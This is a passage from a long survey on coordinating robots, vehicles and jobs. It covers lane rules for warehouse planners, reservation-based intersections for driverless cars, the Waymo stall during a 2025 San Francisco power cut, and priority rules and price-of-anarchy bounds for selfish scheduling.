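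Prohibitions helped PIBT more than they helped RHCR. With PIBT, making almost every passage one-way gave the highest throughput on three of five maps: the map with scattered obstacles, the map with rooms and the video-game map. A mixture of one-way and two-way passages did best in the warehouse. On the open floor, weighting moves without banning any did best because the robots had enough space. With RHCR, weights alone did best on two of three maps, and the mixture did best in the warehouse. RHCR plans paths carefully enough that it seldom uses a heavily weighted wrong-way move, so banning such moves changes little. PIBT is more likely to make them, so a ban saves its robots a lot of turning.

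With the mixture of passages, 400 PIBT robots in the warehouse reached 4.42 destinations per step. The 2024 figure was 7.64, but those robots could move sideways without turning, so the difference between the two figures does not measure progress.

Lanes can also change with live traffic. In *Online Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024), software that updated the costs during operation raised the throughput of two planners across four maps. In an earlier system, however, updating the costs made PIBT two to ten times slower.

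### Large vehicles in narrow corridors

Factory vehicles do not fit the grid model well. They vary in size, take different times to cover each stretch and often share two-way corridors that end at a machine. *A traffic management system for large and heterogeneous vehicles* tests a planner for these conditions on three realistic plant layouts. In the smallest layout, the vehicles are 2.9 metres long and 1.6 metres wide.

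The planner uses conflict-based search, which starts with a path for each vehicle and looks for collisions. For each collision, it considers having either the first or the second vehicle keep clear at that moment, and it pursues the more efficient option first. It repeats the process every second, looking at least 30 seconds ahead if it can finish in time. With an expanding window, it looks further ahead for as long as computing time remains. Under a corridor rule, it also checks each vehicle's path all the way through any narrow corridor the vehicle enters, even beyond the usual window.

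The study compares the planner with the first-come reservations and hand-written rules that the company running the software already used. It also tests priority-based search, which tries different priority orders and plans the vehicles one by one under each. The table gives tasks completed per hour, including results with the two features removed.

| Layout | Vehicles | Full planner | First-come | Priority-based | No expanding window | Neither feature |
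|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, narrow corridors | 5 | 208 | 188 | 196 | 201 | 184 |
| Medium, narrow corridors | 10 | 283 | 255 | 258 | 272 | 241 |
| Large, one-way tracks | 20 | 341 | 338 | 338 | 338 | 339 |

The full planner beat first-come reservations by about 11% on the two cramped layouts. Without its two features, it did worse than first-come reservations. Vehicles entered a corridor from both ends before the planner detected the conflict, and deadlocks on the medium layout rose from four to 26. Planning ahead therefore helped only if the plan covered the whole corridor.

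The study concludes that the effect of the two features "depends strongly on the layout". On the large layout, neither feature made a noticeable difference, nor did the choice of planner. Its tracks run one way, so vehicles never meet head-on, which leaves the planner little to resolve. But this layout is also much more spacious than the others, and the study did not test one-way tracks on a cramped floor.

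The comparison probably understates the planner's advantage because it leaves out the time vehicles spent in deadlocks that the software did not detect or resolve. Neither first-come reservations nor priority-based search had a way to resolve them. On the medium layout, in a run of about ten hours, first-come left five deadlocks unresolved and priority-based search left 11. Many of those 11 resemble the corridor with the bay in the middle, where no order of priority works. However, the researchers developed the planner with the company, and the study reports no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

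The number of vehicles mattered as much as the choice of planner. On the medium layout, increasing the fleet from 10 vehicles to 12 cut throughput from 283 tasks per hour to 242. Capping the fleet size would avoid this loss without changing the vehicles or their routes.

### A reflex rule in a crowd

Robots can also do without lanes, rankings or a central planner. In the Harvard-led study *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2026) simulated robots whose only information is the location of their own destination and whether another robot is close in front of them. Each robot heads for its destination and stops when another robot appears within a 120-degree cone ahead. It can still turn while stopped, and drives on once the cone is clear.

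Robots that always aimed straight at their destinations formed jams that never cleared. Liu and colleagues added random errors to the robots' headings so that the robots could turn away from one another. The errors break the symmetry, as the coin toss does in the opening section, but they also lengthen every trip by a factor of about e^(σ²/2), where σ is the typical error in radians. A σ of 0.5 adds 13% to the distance, and a σ of 1.5 roughly triples it. Throughput was highest when the errors were just large enough to keep big jams from lasting.

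A slightly more complex reflex, in which a robot drives straight towards its destination and picks a random direction only when something is in its way, worked about twice as well. Liu and colleagues compared it with Cooperative A*, a form of prioritised planning in which each robot plans around the complete paths of those before it. The reflex almost matched the planner when there were few robots, but it fell behind in denser crowds and reached only about 30% of the planner's maximum throughput. At its best, however, robots using the reflex reached 80 times as many destinations per second of computing as those using the planner.

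That saving matters for tiny robots or places with poor communications. A warehouse owner cares more about deliveries per hour, and central coordination can take little computation. In the 2024 lane experiments, PIBT needed just over a second to control 400 robots for 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues did not include PIBT in their comparison, so their result shows that simple reflexes need much less computation than one computation-heavy planner, but it doesn't show that they are the best of the lightweight methods.

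They also tested the version with constant random errors on small wheeled robots in an arena 1.2 metres across. Throughput peaked at the same level of error as in matching simulations, even though the robots' speeds varied and their sensing was slow. Each robot relied on an overhead camera to detect its position and whether its way was clear, so the robots were not fully independent.

### Stalled robots, late robots and people

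Grid planners usually assume that every move takes one time step and always succeeds, so a late robot may still be in a cell the plan has assigned to another. *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) adapts PIBT's priorities to robots whose moves take different lengths of time. This handles known differences in speed but not breakdowns.

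A stalled robot undermines PIBT's guarantee, because it can't move even when it inherits priority. If the software recognises the fault, it can treat the robot as an obstacle. On an open grid, the remaining cells still lie on loops, so the other robots can go round unless one of them has the blocked cell as its destination. In an aisle one robot wide, the stalled robot may cut off everything behind it. Strict one-way lanes can make this worse, because the only way round may run against the permitted direction. Lanes that penalise wrong-way travel rather than forbid it leave that route open.

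To keep delays from causing collisions, the factory system reserves track for each vehicle a few seconds of travel at a time. A vehicle brakes to a stop if it runs out of reserved segments, and it releases each segment only after driving through it. If one vehicle is late, the others wait for it. This reservation system is closer to an enforced rule than the Stanford traffic laws were, though it still relies on each vehicle's brakes and controller.

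Reserving more track makes delays spread further. When the researchers extended the reservations from six seconds of travel to ten, throughput on the small layout fell from 208 tasks per hour to 199, partly because a vehicle that slowed for an obstacle blocked more of the floor for others. On the large one-way layout, the longer reservations made no difference.

A person in the aisle causes the same kind of delay. When a vehicle's safety scanner detects someone, the vehicle stops and keeps its reserved segments until it can move on. It cannot steer round the person because it has to follow the path it received with its task. The researchers list replanning around obstacles as future work.

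An operator also has to clear the deadlocks that the software cannot resolve, by switching the stuck vehicles to manual control and driving them out. On the small layout with seven vehicles, the system resolved only 75% of deadlocks. In most of the rest, the vehicles had no possible move that would free them.

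## Reservations and signals for driverless cars at intersections

The robots in a warehouse usually belong to one company, but the cars at an intersection belong to many people, and each carries someone who would like to go first. In *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004), Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, designed an intersection for driverless cars where software that takes reservations replaces the traffic light. They developed the design further in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008). Each car reserves a specific time in the intersection before it arrives, so most cars can cross without stopping. The factory vehicles in the previous section also reserve their path, but only a few seconds of travel at a time.

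### Booking a path across the junction

A program called the intersection manager runs each junction. It divides the junction into a grid of tiles and records which car holds each tile at each moment. Suppose a northbound car is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, so it will arrive in four seconds. It sends a request that gives its arrival time, its speed on arrival, its lane and whether it will turn. The request also gives the car's size and how sharply it can accelerate, brake and steer.

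The manager then simulates the crossing. It first assumes that the northbound car accelerates as hard as it can once inside, and calculates which tiles the car and a safety margin would cover at each time step. If a westbound car has already reserved one of those tiles for the same moment, the manager repeats the simulation with the northbound car at a steady 15 metres per second. If the northbound car would now reach the tile after the westbound car has cleared it, the manager reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation stating when the car must arrive, how early or late it may be, and what speed to keep. If both simulations fail, the manager rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another half a second later.

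Dresner and Stone call this policy first come, first served, because existing bookings stand and each new request has to fit around them. The manager does not let a car cross at a steady speed if it would arrive at less than 10 metres per second, since a slow car occupies tiles for too long. An early version did not let cars accelerate inside the junction. Each car that slowed down made the next one slow down more, until traffic came to a standstill.

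A lost message causes delay but no collision, because a car may not enter the intersection without a confirmation. No barrier stops a car from entering without one, so the booking system is a posted rule. Dresner and Stone promise safety only if cars follow the protocol and do not break down.

Dresner and Stone tested the system in simulation, measuring delay as the extra travel time the junction causes. With one lane in each direction and about one car arriving per second, queues grew faster than traffic lights could clear them, whether the lights had a cycle of 10, 30 or 50 seconds. A reservation system with only four tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. The lights ran on fixed cycles, and lights that respond to traffic do better, but they put the improvement from one such system at about 20%, which would still leave delays far longer than with reservations.

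A more detailed simulation had three lanes in each direction, turning cars and a grid of 24 by 24 tiles. The average delay under reservations peaked at about 0.35 seconds. At a simulated stop sign, cars in light traffic took about three seconds longer than they would have taken to cross unobstructed, and delays grew as traffic increased. The simulation favored the stop sign, because the manager told each stopped car exactly when it could go.

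Finer grids did not always help. With two lanes in each direction, a three-by-three grid of tiles caused longer delays than a two-by-two grid, because cars travelling in opposite directions both needed the middle row even though their paths never crossed.

### Adding human drivers

Human drivers cannot send requests or follow a schedule of accelerations, so Dresner and Stone kept traffic lights for them. When a lane has a green light, any car in it may go, and the manager confirms every request from that lane. On yellow, it refuses all requests from the lane. On red, human drivers wait, but an automated car can still cross if the manager finds a free path. That path must avoid every tile that a car with a green or yellow light could use, so the manager does not need data on the human drivers' positions.

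When many drivers are human, the lights turn green for all lanes from one direction at the same time. In a simulation where half of the cars were automated, the average delay was lower than with ordinary lights, and human drivers waited no longer. Some waited slightly less because automated cars ahead of them left the queue while the light was red.

Once fewer than about 10% of drivers are human, the lights can turn green for one lane at a time, which leaves more of the junction free for driverless cars to reserve. This cut the average delay sharply, but human drivers had to wait while every other lane took its turn. When they made up 5% of traffic, they waited longer than at ordinary lights unless the roads were busy. Dresner and Stone consider the longer waits justified by the benefit to the other 95%, and see them as an added incentive to buy an automated car. The system also makes people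 who cannot afford one wait longer so that others have shorter trips.

The simulated human drivers kept two seconds behind the car in front and stopped for a yellow or red light whenever they could. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026), popular traffic simulators still rely on simple driving rules or replay recorded journeys, so they miss much of the variety in how people drive and adapt to others.

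Newer simulations do not all find that more automation is better. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) trained software by trial and error to control a junction's signals. Of the mixtures tested, an even split between human-driven and automated cars had the best average score for safety and efficiency combined. In Dresner and Stone's simulations, by contrast, delay fell each time the share of automated cars rose. Both results can hold because the studies used different control systems and measured different things.

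Researchers have also tested mixed traffic, with automated and human-driven cars, using small physical cars. In *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025), roadside equipment ranked the automated cars and made low-priority cars slow down or stop. In a test with four automated cars and one human-driven car, the equipment went back to managing the automated cars by priority after the human driver had crossed. Its detector missed an automated car, but this did no harm because automated cars report their own positions. Missing the human-driven car would have been more serious, since that car reports nothing. A test with five cars also cannot show how the system handles a long queue.

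### When traffic lights do better

First-come, first-served reservations treat a car from a side street the same as a car on a main road. Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016) showed in *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* that this fairness can make ordinary traffic lights the better choice, even when every car is automated.

In the simplest example, a three-lane main road crosses a one-lane side street. In six seconds, the junction can pass six cars from the main road or two from the side street. In each of two six-second periods, six cars arrive on the main road and two on the side street, so the junction needs four periods to clear them all. A light that lets the main road go first delays only the four side-street cars, by 12 seconds each, or 48 seconds in total. First come, first served passes three main-road cars and one side-street car in every period,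 so twelve cars wait and their delays total 96 seconds.

Reservations can also break up a green wave, in which successive lights turn green as a group of cars reaches them. Suppose six cars on a main road and two on a side street are due at a junction at the same time. The side-street cars can book early because they have a long clear run to the junction. The main-road cars have to get through another junction first, and by the time they request the slot, the side-street cars have already booked it. The six main-road cars then lose six seconds each, or 36 seconds in total. A light timed for the main road would have delayed only the two side-street cars, by a total of 12 seconds.

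The most serious problem arises when drivers choose their routes. Levin and colleagues imagine 1,800 cars an hour choosing between a main road that takes 80 seconds and a shortcut that takes 60 but can carry only 1,200 cars an hour. The traffic light where the roads rejoin gives the shortcut 10 seconds of green for every 60 it gives the main road. This adds nearly 30 seconds to the shortcut, so everyone takes the main road and traffic flows freely.

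If reservations replace the light, the wait on the short cut almost disappears and every driver prefers that route. A queue forms before the fork and grows by 600 cars an hour. A driver who reaches the fork finds both roads clear and still saves time by taking the short cut. This is an equilibrium, as when all ten drivers took the short road in the opening section, but here the queue grows for as long as the demand lasts. To prevent the queue, the manager would have to charge or delay cars on the short cut even when nobody was waiting on the main road.

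Levin and colleagues then simulated three parts of the road network in Austin, Texas. The table gives the average travel time per car, in minutes, at the highest demand they tested in each area.

| Area | Existing controls | First-come reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Two main roads and nearby junctions | 26.4 | 32.5 |
| Motorway with slip roads | 5.4 | 15.6 |
| Downtown | 15.5 | 7.5 |

On the two main roads, reservations worked better than signals only in light traffic. The motorway has no signals, so reservations there were compared with ordinary merging. Most of the delay on the motorway was to cars trying to join it, and Levin and colleagues could not establish why. They suggest that the motorway's extra lanes let cars already on it submit requests faster. Reservations halved travel times downtown, where most of the 546 junctions connect streets of similar size and drivers can take another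 route if one fills up.

These losses come from serving cars in the order they request slots. A manager can always match a traffic light by granting slots only during what would be the green period, so for any light, some reservation policy does at least as well. Levin (2017), in *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles*, proposed that the manager assign slots itself instead of answering requests. *Optimal Placement of Reservation-Based Intersections in Urban Networks* keeps both lights and reservations and searches for the best places to put each. *LIDSA* (2026) criticizes reservation systems more broadly for ignoring a car's intent, its priority and the context, and proposes software that uses these to assign right of way.

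### Early requests, false requests and bids

When bookings go to whoever asks first, cars have a reason to ask early. In Dresner and Stone's first version, cars at the back of a lane, expecting to speed up, booked slots that the front car needed. They then had to cancel because the front car was still in their way. This could happen many times before the front car got a booking.

To prevent this, the manager estimates each car's distance by multiplying its stated arrival speed by the time until it arrives. A car due in two seconds at 25 metres per second counts as 50 metres away. After refusing a car, the manager refuses any car farther back in the same lane until a car at least as close as the refused one has a booking. A car stopped at the line counts as zero metres away, so no car behind it can book first.

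The manager does not ask for positions because cars could lie about them. Dresner and Stone argue that cars have no incentive to misstate their arrival time or speed. A car that claimed to be one second away when it was two seconds away would receive a slot it could not use. But cancelling a booking carries no penalty, so a car that is unsure when it will arrive can book an early slot and give it up later. Dresner and Stone's driving software does this in moderation, starting with the earliest possible arrival time and becoming more cautious after it has had to cancel.

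Some abuses need separate safeguards. A refused car could flood the manager with new requests, so the manager ignores it for up to half a second. While an emergency vehicle approaches, the manager grants bookings only to cars in that vehicle's lane, to clear the way ahead of it. In the simulation, any car could falsely claim emergency status by setting a flag, but Dresner and Stone say that a real system would need something like a secret key to verify the claim.

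If the manager could withdraw bookings, it could move the two side-street cars to a later slot, which would help with the green wave. Levin and colleagues warn that a selfishly programmed car might ignore the withdrawal, which would be dangerous. Similarly, Dresner and Stone's manager cannot withdraw bookings because a car has no incentive to acknowledge the message.

Auctions would give priority to the cars whose passengers bid most. This could help someone rushing to catch a flight, but bids depend on wealth as well as urgency. A rich passenger in no hurry could outbid a poor one who is late for work. Traders face a related problem when an exchange sells priority, as a later section explains.

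In *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, Levin and Boyles found that simple auctions beat first come, first served largely because they introduced randomness, which gave longer queues a larger share of the junction. A free lottery might therefore achieve much of the same benefit without favouring the rich.

Another option is a system by Balan and Luke, described by Dresner and Stone, in which cars that have waited a long time earn credits towards shorter waits at later junctions. It was designed to be fair and also turned out to be reasonably efficient. Dresner and Stone suggest that drivers might similarly accept a long wait one day in return for a quick crossing on a more important day.

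### A car that fails inside the junction

Reservations save time by letting cars pass very close to one another. A car inside the junction therefore has to ignore sensor readings that would normally indicate an imminent collision. Ignoring them becomes dangerous if another car breaks down there.

Dresner and Stone simulated such a failure by stopping one car at a random point in a busy junction. Any car that touched a crashed car also crashed and stopped. The table gives the average number of crashed cars after a minute, including the one that failed, when all the cars were automated.

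| Manager's response | Three lanes each way | Six lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Stops granting bookings | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Also sends a warning, which 60% of cars receive | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Also sends a warning, which all cars receive | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Refusing new bookings prevented most of the crashes, because cars without a booking stop at the line, but it could not help cars that already had one. When those cars receive the warning, they stay out of the junction if they can still stop, and cars already inside start reacting to their sensors again. Dresner and Stone first planned to have every car inside brake at once, but realised that this would create more obstacles. In their final version, each car inside keeps going unless its own sensors detect a collision ahead.

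The manager has to detect the failure quickly. In these tests it did so immediately. When detection was delayed by five seconds, about as many cars crashed as when the manager reacted at once but no car received the warning.

Dresner and Stone estimate that their system would reduce collisions at intersections by more than 80%. They assume that each accident involves one vehicle today and would involve 3.23 vehicles under their system, which is the figure for six lanes without warnings. The system would then be safer overall if it reduced the number of accidents by about 70%. They cite a finding that driver error causes over 95% of accidents, and expect automation to eliminate those accidents. Their estimate therefore depends on driverless cars not introducing new errors.

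The manager could also fail. Cars may not enter without a booking, so they would all stop at the line and stay there. *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a version in which cars coordinate directly with one another, without a manager. This version keeps many of the benefits of reservations when traffic is light or moderate, but a manager is most useful on busy roads.

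### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis in San Francisco rely on the same traffic lights as everyone else. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put many of those lights out. Although these were ordinary signals rather than a reservation system, the robotaxis still had to cross junctions without the equipment that normally controls who goes first.

The outage affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars froze mid-trip across the city, and social media videos showed several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

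Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. A car sometimes requests a remote check to confirm its choice is safe. During the outage, so many cars requested checks that a backlog built up, and some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark lights. It does not report how many cars stalled or for how long, so readers cannot tell from the 7,000 successful crossings how often the fallback failed.

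To see how the backlog could form, suppose Waymo's support staff can answer ten requests a minute. If 200 requests arrive evenly over a day, almost no car has to wait, but if they all arrive within the same minute, the last car waits 20 minutes. Waymo's cars run the same software, so when the lights went out across the city, many of them requested help from the same support service for the same reason. As with the two courteous robots in the narrow passage, caution that makes sense for one car caused a blockage when many cars acted on it at once.

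Some robotaxis also blocked others, according to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law school research centre. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately. Staff who answer requests in the order they arrive may clear a boxed-in car while the car blocking it is still waiting for an answer. Warehouse software avoids this by passing a blocked robot's priority to the robot in its way.

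As the outage continued, Waymo suspended its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park. It then brought them back to their depots in scheduled waves, which kept the whole fleet from returning to the streets at once.

Waymo introduced the remote checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the December outage, it began updating its fleet with information about regional power cuts so that cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for first responders. The software update should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but the cars will still share software and a support service. Another event that leads them all to request help at once could create a new backlog, and Waymo's announcement includes no rule for deciding which car to help first.

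## Priority rules on shared machines used by selfish jobs

When several machines offer the same service, each user has to choose which queue to join. Shoppers join the checkout line that looks quickest, and a program that can run on any of several servers does much the same. *Coordination Mechanisms*, first presented by Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati in 2004, examined how much the order of service within each queue could improve the overall result when users choose their own queues. *Coordination Mechanisms for Selfish Scheduling*, by Immorlica, Li and colleagues (2006), extended the work to machines that differ from one another.

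A coordination mechanism gives each machine a rule for ordering its jobs. The designer announces the rules before knowing which jobs will arrive, and each rule can use information only about the jobs on its own machine. Every job belongs to a separate selfish agent, who picks the machine that will finish it soonest, given where the other jobs are. The designer wants a low makespan, the time at which the last job ends.

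Selfish jobs are strategic agents, so the designer has to predict which machines they will settle on. The price of anarchy is the makespan in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible makespan.

### Three schedules on two machines

Suppose two identical machines both run the shortest job first, and the jobs have lengths 1, 1 and 2. A short job runs before the long one on either machine, so only the other short job can delay it. The short jobs therefore choose different machines and finish at time 1, while the long job waits behind one of them and finishes at time 3. If the short jobs shared one machine and the long job had the other, all three would finish by time 2. But the second short job would then finish at time 2 instead of 1, so it would switch machines.

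More considerate jobs might not do better. If both short jobs moved at the same moment to make room for the long one, they would swap machines, much like the two courteous robots in the narrow passage.

If both machines serve the longest job first and the jobs have lengths 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, the two jobs of length 3 start on separate machines. Two of the jobs of length 2 run next and end at time 5, and the last job ends at time 7. The best schedule puts both jobs of length 3 on one machine and the three jobs of length 2 on the other, so both machines finish at time 6.

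If a machine doesn't order its jobs, it runs them all in parallel, and each job finishes only when the machine's whole load is done. Suppose two machines share jobs of length 2, 2, 1 and 1. Both long jobs can end up on one machine, which finishes at 4, and both short jobs on the other, which finishes at 2. This is an equilibrium, because a long job that switched would still finish at 4. Pairing each long job with a short one is also an equilibrium, and every job would finish by 3, but nothing ensures that the jobs reach it instead.

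These examples are the worst cases for two machines. The table compares them with the general bounds that Christodoulou, Immorlica and their colleagues give for m identical machines.

| Rule | Makespan in the example | Best possible | Price of anarchy, m machines | 2 machines | 10 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 3 | 2 | 2 − 1/m | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| No ordering | 4 | 3 | 2 − 2/(m+1) | 1.33 | 1.82 |
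| Longest first | 7 | 6 | 4/3 − 1/(3m) | 1.17 | 1.30 |

By this measure, shortest first is slightly worse than having no ordering at all.

### Why longest first does best

Suppose the last job to end has length p and starts at time s. Under either ordering, every other machine must be busy with higher-priority jobs until at least s, since otherwise this job would have moved. The machines therefore have at least ms + p units of work in total, which would take at least s + p/m even if split equally. The last job ends at s + p, which is at most p(1 − 1/m) later than the best makespan. On two machines, this difference is at most half the length of the last job.

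Under shortest first, the last job can be the longest. In the first example it has length 2, equal to the best makespan, and the loss is 1. Under longest first, the big jobs are placed first and small ones fill the gaps. If the last job is longer than a third of the best makespan, no machine in the best schedule can hold three jobs of that length or more, and longest first is already optimal. Otherwise, the loss is at most (1 − 1/m)/3 of the best makespan, which gives the bound in the table.

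The argument comes from R. L. Graham's 1960s work on a central scheduler that places jobs one at a time. It also applies to selfish jobs because, as Immorlica and colleagues show, when each machine runs its longest jobs first, the jobs settle into an assignment that such a scheduler could have produced.

The comparison covers only the worst-case makespan. With jobs of length 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, shortest first also finishes the last job at time 7, but jobs finish at time 4 on average instead of 4.6. An operator who cares about typical waiting times might prefer shortest first.

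Jobs can also choose machines at random, which makes the outcome worse. Suppose two jobs of length 1 each toss a coin to choose between two machines. Neither gains by choosing differently while the other keeps tossing, so this is an equilibrium too. Half the time they land on the same machine, so the expected makespan is 1.5 instead of 1. With m such jobs on m machines, the expected length of the longest queue grows without limit as m increases. Even the longest-first rule has this weakness if the machines are identical.

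Christodoulou and colleagues prevent ties by adding tiny delays that differ between machines. With nine machines, for example, every job on machine 8 finishes at a time ending in the digit 8, so a job that would have finished at 1.362 finishes at 1.368. A job's finishing time is therefore never the same on two machines. This gives the longest job a single best machine, then the second longest, and so on. Only one equilibrium remains, and the bound of 4/3 − 1/(3m) holds apart from the tiny delays.

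### When the machines differ

When machines differ, the bounds are worse and the rules rank differently. In the table, "log m" means the price of anarchy rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of machines doubles.

| Machines | No ordering | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Below 2 | Below 2 | Below 4/3 |
| Some faster than others | Slightly slower than log m | log m | Between 1.54 and 1.58 |
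| Each job can use only some machines | Slightly slower than log m | log m | log m |
| Each job has its own speed on each machine | No limit | At most m | No limit |

A small example explains the third row. Take four machines and four jobs of length 1, with ties going to the lower-numbered job. Job 1 can run on any machine, job 2 on the first three, job 3 on the first two, and job 4 only on the first. Job 1 runs first on any machine, so it loses nothing by choosing machine 1. Job 2 takes machine 2, and job 3 queues on machine 1. Job 4 then queues behind job 3 and finishes at time 3. If job 1 had used machine 4, job 2 machine 3 and job 3 machine 2, every job would have finished at time 1. With eight machines, the same pattern finishes at time 4.

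Reversing the ranking would solve this case, but the designer must choose the ranking before knowing which jobs are inflexible. Immorlica and colleagues prove that no fixed ranking shared by all the machines can avoid the problem.

In the last row, longest first goes from the best rule to a useless one. Suppose job A takes one hour on machine 1 and 100 hours on machine 2, and job B the reverse. If each is on its slower machine, both finish after 100 hours. Under longest first, A would run after B if it moved to machine 1, and would finish after 101 hours. The same holds for B on machine 2, so neither job moves, though swapping would let both finish in an hour. With no ordering, the jobs stay put for the same reason. Under shortest first, A would run before B on machine 1, so it moves, and both jobs end up on their faster machines.

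Under shortest first, the equilibrium can still be worse than the optimum by a factor proportional to the number of machines, m. Immorlica and colleagues credit this result to Azar, Jain and Mirrokni. Machines can do better if they also know how long a job would take elsewhere, because each can then give priority to the jobs that suit it best, such as A on machine 1. According to *Non-clairvoyant Scheduling Games* (2011), ranking jobs by inefficiency like this reduces the price of anarchy to the order of log m. *An almost ideal coordination mechanism for unrelated machine scheduling* (2016) presents a rule that also has a logarithmic price of anarchy, and whose best equilibrium is within a constant factor of the optimum for any number of machines.

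### Padding a job

All these bounds assume that the machines have the correct length of each job. If the owners report the lengths, the longest-first rule gives them a reason to exaggerate. Immorlica and colleagues point out that an owner could pad a job with empty cycles, in which the processor does nothing useful.

In the longest-first example, the job that ended at 7 has a true length of 2. If it pads itself to 3.1, it becomes the longest job, goes first and ends at 3.1. One of the jobs of length 3 then doesn't finish until 6. If all three short jobs pad themselves to 3.1, the makespan rises from 7 to 9.1, because the machines run the empty cycles. The jobs of length 3 would then have a reason to pad too.

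Under shortest first, a job that overstates its length can only move back in the queue. Understating it would move the job forward, but the papers on truthful scheduling assume that jobs can't do this, which is reasonable where a machine can cut a job off when its declared time runs out. Under that assumption, shortest first is truthful, meaning that no job gains by misstating its length, but its bound on two machines is 1.5, compared with 1.17 for longest first.

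In *Truthful algorithms for scheduling selfish tasks on parallel machines*, Angel, Bampis and Pascual (2006) choose at random between longest first and a delayed version of shortest first, because no truthful rule without randomness has a better bound than shortest first. On two machines, their central scheduler uses longest first with probability 1/3. Otherwise it uses the delayed rule, in which jobs alternate between the machines and each starts when the one before it is half done.

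With these probabilities, a job cannot expect to gain by padding itself, even if the machine does not make it run the padding. Suppose a job pads itself enough to become longer than jobs with a total length of 6. Under longest first, it starts at most 6 units earlier, an expected gain of at most 1/3 × 6 = 2. Under the delayed rule, it starts 3 units later, an expected loss of 2/3 × 3 = 2.

This scheduler must assign jobs to machines itself, because each job's start depends on what is happening on the other machine. Angel and colleagues also designed a version that lets each job choose its machine. One machine always runs the shortest job first, and the other does so with probability 2/3 and otherwise runs the longest first. This version is truthful only if job lengths come from a restricted list, such as 1, 1.5, 2.25 and higher powers of 1.5. Rounding other lengths up to the next value on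 the list could add almost half to a job's running time, much more than the rule saves.

| Rule on two identical machines | Bound | Truthful | Who places the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest first | 1.17 | No | Their owners |
| Random mix with delays | 1.39 | Yes | A central scheduler |
| Random mix on one machine | 1.44 | For restricted lengths | Their owners |
| Shortest first | 1.50 | Yes | Their owners |

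The benefit of the delayed mix shrinks as machines are added. With ten machines, its bound is about 1.85, compared with 1.90 for shortest first and 1.30 for longest first with honest jobs. In *Randomized truthful algorithms for scheduling selfish tasks on parallel machines*, Angel, Bampis and Thibault (2012) later lowered the expected ratio to just over 1.5 for any fixed number of machines.

### Whether the jobs settle

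An equilibrium is of little use if the jobs never reach it, and constant switching can slow the whole system down. Immorlica and colleagues therefore let the jobs take turns moving to their best machine. Under shortest first, n jobs always reach an equilibrium within n rounds, regardless of how the machines differ or the order in which the jobs take turns.

The proof goes through the jobs one at a time. One job can finish sooner than any other, and once it has chosen its best machine, no other job can delay it, so it never needs to move again. In the next round the same is true of a second job, and so on.

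A case with three jobs of length 1, 2 and 3 needs all three rounds. Each starts on its own machine, and each machine is very slightly faster than the one before. The longest job moves first in every round:

1. The longest job is already on the fastest machine and stays. The other two join it there and go ahead of it.
2. The longest job escapes to the second-fastest machine. The middle job follows and goes ahead of it again.
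3. The longest job moves to the slowest machine, where nobody has a reason to follow.

Longest first also settles within n rounds, except when each job has its own speed on each machine. Immorlica and colleagues could not prove that it settles in that case, or determine whether an equilibrium always exists in that case if machines serve jobs in random order.

The guarantees apply to jobs that move one at a time. Suppose two jobs of length 1 are on the same machine with no ordering, and the other machine is empty. Each could end at 1 instead of 2 by moving alone, so both move, and they can keep switching together forever. A priority ordering prevents this because the first-ranked job already ends at 1, so only the second would finish earlier by moving.

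### Tolls, delays and auctions

Christodoulou and colleagues chose not to use payments, the more familiar way to influence selfish agents. In the opening section's example, a toll worth five minutes on the crowded short road could persuade five of the ten drivers to leave it, saving 25 minutes in total. But the five who stayed would pay tolls worth 25 minutes, so the drivers as a group would be no better off unless the money was returned to them.

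Taxes do not always cancel the benefit in this way. In *Multi-Agent Path Finding for Self Interested Agents* (2013), Bnaya, Stern and colleagues tested several tax schemes on simulated agents that follow a path only if it is the best one for them. Well-designed taxes reduced the agents' total cost, including the taxes, below what it was without coordination.

Delays can replace tolls. If the short road became extremely slow whenever more than five cars used it, exactly five drivers would take it, and nobody would suffer the delay or pay anything. Christodoulou and colleagues studied this kind of threat in road networks. When a network consists only of roads joined end to end or side by side, the worst-off driver's travel time in any equilibrium is at most n times the optimum, where n is the number of drivers. In a more complex network with four drivers, the drivers can settle on routes where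 they do suffer the delays and none can escape by switching alone, so the loss has no upper limit.

Auctions let agents state how much a delay costs them. In *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study the warehouse planners' problem but assume that each robot or drone has a different owner. Each owner reports how much arriving is worth and how much each time step costs. The software chooses the paths that maximize total reported value minus travel costs, then charges each owner for the harm its presence causes the others.

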